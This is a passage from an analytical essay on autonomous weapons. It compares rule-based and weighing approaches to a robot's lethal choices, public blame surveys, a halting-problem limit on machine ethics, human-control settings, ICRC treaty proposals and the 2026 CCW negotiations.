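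**Payne's rules** give two answers. The operator doesn't want the family dead, so if "only kill those I want it to" is absolute, the robot can't risk shelling the house. It drives into the line of fire instead, because withdrawing would abandon the mission. But if the mission outranks the limits on killing, or "want" covers deaths that the operator merely accepts, the robot shells the house. Even the self-sacrifice rule would push it towards shelling, because driving into the line of fire would cut the radio's chance of arriving from 90% to 70%, which is "at the expense of the mission".

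**Arkin's requirements** make the answer depend on a number set before the mission. Say the robot is 97% sure that the gunner is a combatant, no prohibition covers the house, and the robot has orders to engage anyone who attacks the escort. The governor then looks up whether the expected harm is acceptable. If its designers count 0.8 civilian deaths as "medium" damage, the governor blocks the shell for a target at necessity level 2 and permits it at level 3. If the shell is blocked, the planning software can look for another plan, and would probably choose to drive into the line of fire, since the robot's survival has a low priority. At level 3 the governor approves the shell without checking whether the robot's hull could provide most of the same protection, because its search compares weapons only with one another, not with plans that involve no shooting.

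**The law of war** permits the soldiers to fight the gunner, since the gunfire leaves no doubt that the enemy is using the house. The family is still protected. Whether 0.8 expected civilian deaths would be excessive depends on the advantage of stopping the gunner and getting the radio through, and reasonable commanders could disagree. The duty to take feasible precautions makes the shell harder to defend. Compared with driving into the line of fire, the shell saves the robot and an expected 0.2 soldiers' lives, and raises the radio's chance of arriving by 20 percentage points, but it adds 0.8 expected deaths in the family. A lawyer could reply that the duty governs how an army attacks and doesn't require it to sacrifice its equipment instead of attacking. If the shell is unlawful, the commander may lawfully choose either of the other two options.

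Weighing gives a single answer only after someone has decided how much the radio's arrival matters. Suppose each death counts as a loss of 100 points, the loss of the robot as 10 and the radio's failure to arrive as 50, with the gunner's life left out. The expected loss is then 105 points for the shell, 65 for driving into the line of fire and 80 for withdrawing, so the robot should sacrifice itself. If the radio were worth less than about 29 points, the group should withdraw. The shell would be the best option only if the radio were worth more than 250 points, or two and a half lives.

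The chance that the family is at home matters just as much. With the radio at 50 points, the shell is the best option if that chance is below 20%. If the robot could learn for certain whether the house was empty, its expected loss would fall from 65 to 41, so looking would be worthwhile as long as the delay added less than about 0.24 expected soldiers' deaths.

All of this assumes there are only three options. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) describes the trolley problem as fundamentally about justifying harm, with the dilemma fixed and each new variable or technology changing the moral calculation. The escort case has the same weakness. A real robot might lay smoke, or the soldiers might have taken another route that morning, but a program that only compares the options it has been given won't detect that others are missing.

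### How people judge a pilot and a machine

Armies may also want to know which choices the public would accept. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a human drone pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would risk a child's life, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack.

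In the published version, *AI in the Sky* (2019), 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone. Among those who were, more than 80% said that the agent should launch, and they applied the same standard to the machines as to the pilot. But because so many people would not judge the drone, those who said it should launch were only a little over two-fifths of everyone asked about it.

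According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, respondents blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either choice. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see the pilot as part of a social structure that can justify some of the pilot's actions, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

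Other experiments have had mixed results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews studies in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Malle, Voiklis and their colleagues found that people thought the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human. Participants blamed humans much more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost equally for both. Komatsu and colleagues found no difference between humans and robots in how wrong people thought the choice was. Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making such decisions at all.

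People blamed the human pilot more for holding back, but they blamed humans in the sacrifice studies more for acting. So people don't simply prefer inaction, and the military setting may have changed what they expected. More consistently, people blame robots about equally for either choice. Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each *should* decide. This is a reason not to give robots looser rules than soldiers, but surveys about imaginary cases can't establish whether the rules are right.

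### Whether a program can always find the right choice

Even if everyone agreed on what a robot should do, no program could work out the right choice in every possible case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) reaches this conclusion through four versions of the trolley problem. In one, both choices are bad. In another, a villain at the railway switch may be about to change her mind. In a third, she is pulling the switch, but nobody knows that it has rusted solid. Both humans and robots can go wrong in these three cases.

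In the last version, the villain has become an engineer and written new software for the switch. She hands over the complete code and promises that it always finishes quickly. A robot must release her if the software is safe, and keep her in custody if any input could make it send a trolley towards workers on the track. The code determines the right answer, but no program can find that answer for every piece of software she might have written.

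The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program called Oracle could always determine this correctly, someone could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes a program's code as input and uses Oracle to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If so, Contrary runs forever; otherwise, it stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Oracle predicts. This contradicts the assumption that Oracle is always correct, so Oracle can't exist.

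The engineer can build this problem into software that always finishes. She takes any program *B* and writes switch software that runs *B* for one step per character of input. If *B* has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. Each run is short, but some input will endanger the workers if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether such software might endanger the workers could therefore solve the halting problem.

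Englert and colleagues give a military version in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code, and must use deadly force if and only if it is malicious. Any such inspection program will fail on some convoys. They acknowledge that these cases may be rare and artificial, and they don't claim that a human inspector would do better.

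The theorem also allows engineers to check a particular robot. It rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program and for inputs of any length. If the switch software reads only 20 yes-or-no signals, keeps no memory between runs and always finishes, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations. Real robots have far more possible states, but their memory is finite, and engineers can write the part that controls the gun in a restricted form that software can check.

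An inspector can also refuse to approve any software without a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof may be difficult or impossible, but a computer can check one once it is written. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines, including autonomous weapons, supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. This rule would reject some safe programs because their makers couldn't prove them safe, but that is a much smaller mistake than approving a dangerous one. In the railway example, it would mean leaving the new software uninstalled and letting the engineer go home.

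They oppose developing these weapons at all, and worry that a government might excuse a robot's war crime as a "*provably* unavoidable exception". That would misuse the theorem, which proves only that any inspection program must fail on some software, so it doesn't show that a particular robot's killings were unavoidable. A government that had sent the robot out without a proof would still have to explain that decision.

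## Whether the limits belong in the machine or on its users

People would have to give that explanation, because the law of war places no duties on robots. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum where states discuss autonomous weapons, considered it a possible point of agreement that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A draft from early 2026 added that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, welcomed this addition.

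That argument leads easily to the view that ethical rules inside a robot miss the point. An attack is lawful only if a person has judged that it meets the tests of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Matching a man to a target profile is not such a judgement, however carefully somebody wrote the profile. On this view, the important questions are who activated the robot, where, for how long and with what knowledge, and a governor like Arkin's distracts from them or gives a careless commander an excuse.

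This argument is right about who has to answer for a death, but the software still matters. A commander who sets the robot to hold its fire within 50 metres of a civilian has taken a precaution, much like one who orders a platoon to stay off a village street. The commander has made the judgement, leaving the robot only to measure the distance. The argument does count against activating the robot with an order such as "armed persons on this road" and relying on its software to work out whom to spare, because then nobody has judged the attacks that follow.

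### What restraints in the machine can add

People are also slow and make mistakes, so requiring human control could lead to deaths that a well-built machine would prevent. Russia told other states in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" and could significantly reduce harmful effects, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia offered no evidence, and the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July was Russian. In a more guarded resolution, the UN General Assembly recognised that new technology could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

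A better argument than Russia's is that an operator's approval can be out of date by the time the robot fires. Suppose the operator has to approve every shot. The video takes one second to reach the operator's screen, the operator takes two seconds to decide, and the command takes half a second to travel back. If the rifleman drops his weapon and raises his hands in those three and a half seconds, the robot fires at a man who is surrendering, even though the operator approved a lawful shot. A check inside the robot that blocks fire at raised hands could save him, because it uses the camera's current image.

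Approval can also mean very little. A Lieber Institute post points out that it shows a commander authorised an action, not that the commander understood the recommendation. If a robot proposes 100 attacks, 20 of which would hit farmers, an operator who examines every proposal and spots nine mistakes in ten will stop 18 of the 20. An operator who has time to examine only one proposal in ten, and approves the rest, will stop about two. In both cases, the army's records would show a human decision on all 100 attacks.

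None of this shows that an army should remove the operator. It should instead give the busy operator fewer robots to supervise, and use both the operator and the machine's built-in check to protect the man with his hands up.

The two kinds of limit can work together if people decide what the robot may attack and its own restraints can only narrow that permission. A faulty check for surrender may then fail to save someone, but it can't make the robot shoot anyone its orders excluded. Payne's robot, by contrast, may "work creatively" to achieve its user's aims. The restraints can still do harm by blocking a shot that would have protected people in the depot, so an army has to test them for that error too.

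Commanders may relax their own limits because they trust the restraints built into the robot. If a check stops 90% of wrongful shots and the commander responds by sending the robot into ten times as many encounters, just as many people will be wrongly killed as before. Commanders should therefore set limits as if the restraints did not exist, at least until realistic tests have shown how often they work.

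### The parts of human control

Most human control of an autonomous armed robot happens before the robot meets anyone. In 2023 the expert group recommended limiting the types of target, the duration and the scope of an operation, and training the operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, also lists limits on the number of attacks. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, adds criteria that concern the operator, including understanding the system, being able to predict and monitor it, and having effective ways to intervene.

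An army could apply all of these to the robot on the depot road:

| Part of human control | Setting for the road robot | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Enemy armoured vehicles only | The rifleman, the farmers, the wounded sniper and a curious child are not targets |
| Place | 400 metres of road, away from the farmhouse | The robot leaves a vehicle parked beside the family's house alone |
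| Duration | One night, after which someone must activate it again | An order from Monday can't cause an attack during Wednesday's ceasefire |
| Scale | One attack, after which the operator must renew permission | A mistake about one truck in a convoy doesn't destroy the other nine |
| Knowledge | The operator has seen test results for local vehicles, at night and in rain | The operator knows when not to activate it |
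| Intervention | The operator watches, can stop an attack and can switch the gun off | Someone can act on things the robot has no rule for |

None of these settings requires moral reasoning by the robot. It needs a map, a clock, a counter, a switch and the ability to recognise an armoured vehicle. That recognition is difficult, but the robot doesn't have to decide whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or whether a farmer's death would be excessive. The limits also make it realistic for the operator to assess every possible strike beforehand, as the ICRC thinks the law requires. If 30 people a day use the road, a robot that may shoot at people will have about 900 encounters to get right in a month, while one that may attack only armoured vehicles, for one night on a closed road, may have none.

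The parts also depend on one another. Suppose the robot must wait 20 seconds after marking a vehicle before it fires, so that the operator can look at the vehicle and press stop if necessary. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres in that time. The 400-metre stretch is long enough, but the vehicle would leave a 100-metre stretch after nine seconds, and the army would have to give up either the delay or the attack.

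Knowing the robot's errors helps in setting the other limits. If tests show that it mistakes one tractor in 200 for an armoured vehicle, and 20 tractors use the road each day, the commander can expect it to attack a farmer about every ten days. No commander could reasonably activate it under those conditions. Closing the road to tractors at night and switching the robot off by day would prevent most of these attacks.

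The limits won't protect captured farmers inside an enemy personnel carrier, or a crew climbing out to surrender, unless the operator notices in time. The robot isn't permitted to fire on raiders who come on foot or in a stolen pickup. It can warn them and call the operator, who can aim the gun by remote control, but if the enemy has jammed the link, the raiders can get past. An army that expected this would have to post soldiers on the road.

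### The Red Cross's proposals

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty with two bans, and with limits on every autonomous weapon that the bans leave legal.

The first ban covers unpredictable weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft provision that would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Whether a weapon meets this test depends on where it is used as well as on its software. A robot that is predictable on a closed road might be unpredictable in a market town. A robot that kept changing its own target profile after activation would probably fail everywhere, because it would no longer be the machine the operator assessed.

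The second ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also prohibit target profiles that represent people in some other way. Much of the language comes from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The road robot with its original order, "armed persons on this road", would plainly be illegal. A version of Canning's robot that aimed at rifles would most likely be illegal too, because a profile of a rifle in someone's hands arguably represents the person holding it.

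For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants limits on duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants human supervision, with time to intervene and deactivate the weapon. It would allow attacks only on objects that are military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon launched at the bus in the morning may hit it in the afternoon, when it is protected again. A tank remains a military objective, although its crew can surrender.

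The ICRC has ethical concerns about autonomous weapons, but the specific reasons its working paper gives for the ban on targeting people are legal and practical. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. If armies have these weapons, police forces may want them too, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

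The first reason is the most important. Restricting the robots to places without civilians, such as a trench line that civilians left long ago, would not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and their numbers are likely to grow as an attack goes on. Until robots can recognise these soldiers reliably, the ICRC's argument is stronger. But its proposal would prohibit these weapons "in all circumstances", so the ban would remain even if robots became better than soldiers at recognising surrender. Someone who accepts only the argument from risk would prefer a ban that states had to review every few years. The warnings about police and criminals are better reasons for a permanent ban.

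### What the opposing states object to

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States argues that existing law doesn't require "human control" and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 US delegates refused the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Their phrase is closer to Directive 3000.09, which also refers to judgement. The two standards differ in substance, because a commander can act in good faith and still be unable to stop the robot. "Care" might require the commander to read the test results on tractors, but it less clearly requires a working off switch.

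Russia accepts that human control helps armies obey the law, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or bans. China also says it supports human control, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's position leaves ample room for interpretation. If each state defines control for itself, an army could claim that the original road robot was under human control because a person had switched it on.

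Türkiye opposes a binding treaty and said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control or the sharing of source code, according to a UN transcript. Its point about constant control is reasonable, because a robot limited to a set area, time and type of target doesn't need an operator to steer it, and the ICRC's proposals would not require one. Keeping source code secret is harder to reconcile with control, unless the manufacturer gives users enough test results to predict what the robot will do.

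States have some reason to claim that existing law is enough, since it already forbids attacks on farmers and men who are surrendering. But it doesn't specify how long a robot may run or how much its operator must know about it. States would probably answer those questions differently, and Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

Another practical objection to the anti-personnel ban is that it would burden some armies more than others. An army with plenty of soldiers can post a platoon on the depot road on nights when the enemy jams the link, but an army short of soldiers may have hoped that the robot would make the platoon unnecessary. The history of the mine treaty suggests that such pressures affect whether states accept a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states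 have left it because they fear a Russian attack.

### Negotiations in 2026

States have held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the expert group to write a "set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked on it in 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report on the night of September 4, 2026.

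Delegations reached consensus by weakening the text. The July draft would have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version drops all four words. It also drops the references to ethics and to design and development. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

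A review conference in November then considered the text, but ended early on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the parties instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a funder of campaign groups also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

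Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. In August the campaign had counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and in September Human Rights Watch counted 76. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the 98 include states that are merely open to negotiating, according to JURIST. They may also include states outside the convention, as the 76 did.

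Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports two descriptions of the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots saw it as the lowest common denominator. Both are defensible. The new mandate is for an instrument itself, rather than only elements of one as before. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for mines, though the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away.

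*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December 3 post on the ICRC's law blog, argues that the world urgently needs to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### What the agreed text covers

The definition determines which weapons the rest of the text applies to. Before the experts adopted it, their chair stated for the record that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The road robot therefore seems to count if its software can select its own targets, even if the army bought it for remote operation. A weapon also falls under the definition if it chooses its own targets within a category, such as armed persons, but not if the attack's planners have picked out a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. This closely resembles the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons,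 and it leaves the same doubt about a formation that has scattered. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis of the definition, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

Targeting gets the most attention of the four requirements for an armed robot. The text affirms that the law of war applies, restricts weapons that can't comply with it and requires human judgement and control. It does not ban targeting people, and a rule limiting these weapons to military objectives by nature was gone by July. A post from the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than restate existing law.

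The text restates the law on humane force, so armies still may not cause unnecessary suffering or attack someone who has surrendered. It doesn't settle whether a robot that risks no soldier's life should try harder to capture people. Human Rights Watch notes that the final version refers only to the law of war, while the draft had covered all international law, including human rights law and its stricter limits on killing.

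The text deals with the operator's intent only from the human side. It requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect, but not that a robot understand anyone. This requirement became weaker during the last week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from September 3, records the chair explaining that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording ensures only that the matter "can be understood". An army could arguably meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if its operators never read it.

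The chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing, and also removed the references to design and development. The remaining limits fall mostly on the people who use the weapons. This is consistent with the view that legal duties belong to users, but an operator can't tell from a control panel that the software was never trained on tractors. Engineers could have found this out, but they have fewer duties under this text than under the July draft.

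Nothing in the chair's summary of the elements concerns self-sacrifice. Türkiye raised the opposite case, stating for the record that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions for a weapon's "self-protection" within human-authorised limits. An army could follow every element and still field a robot that fires towards a farmhouse to save itself, provided its commander didn't expect excessive harm to the family inside.
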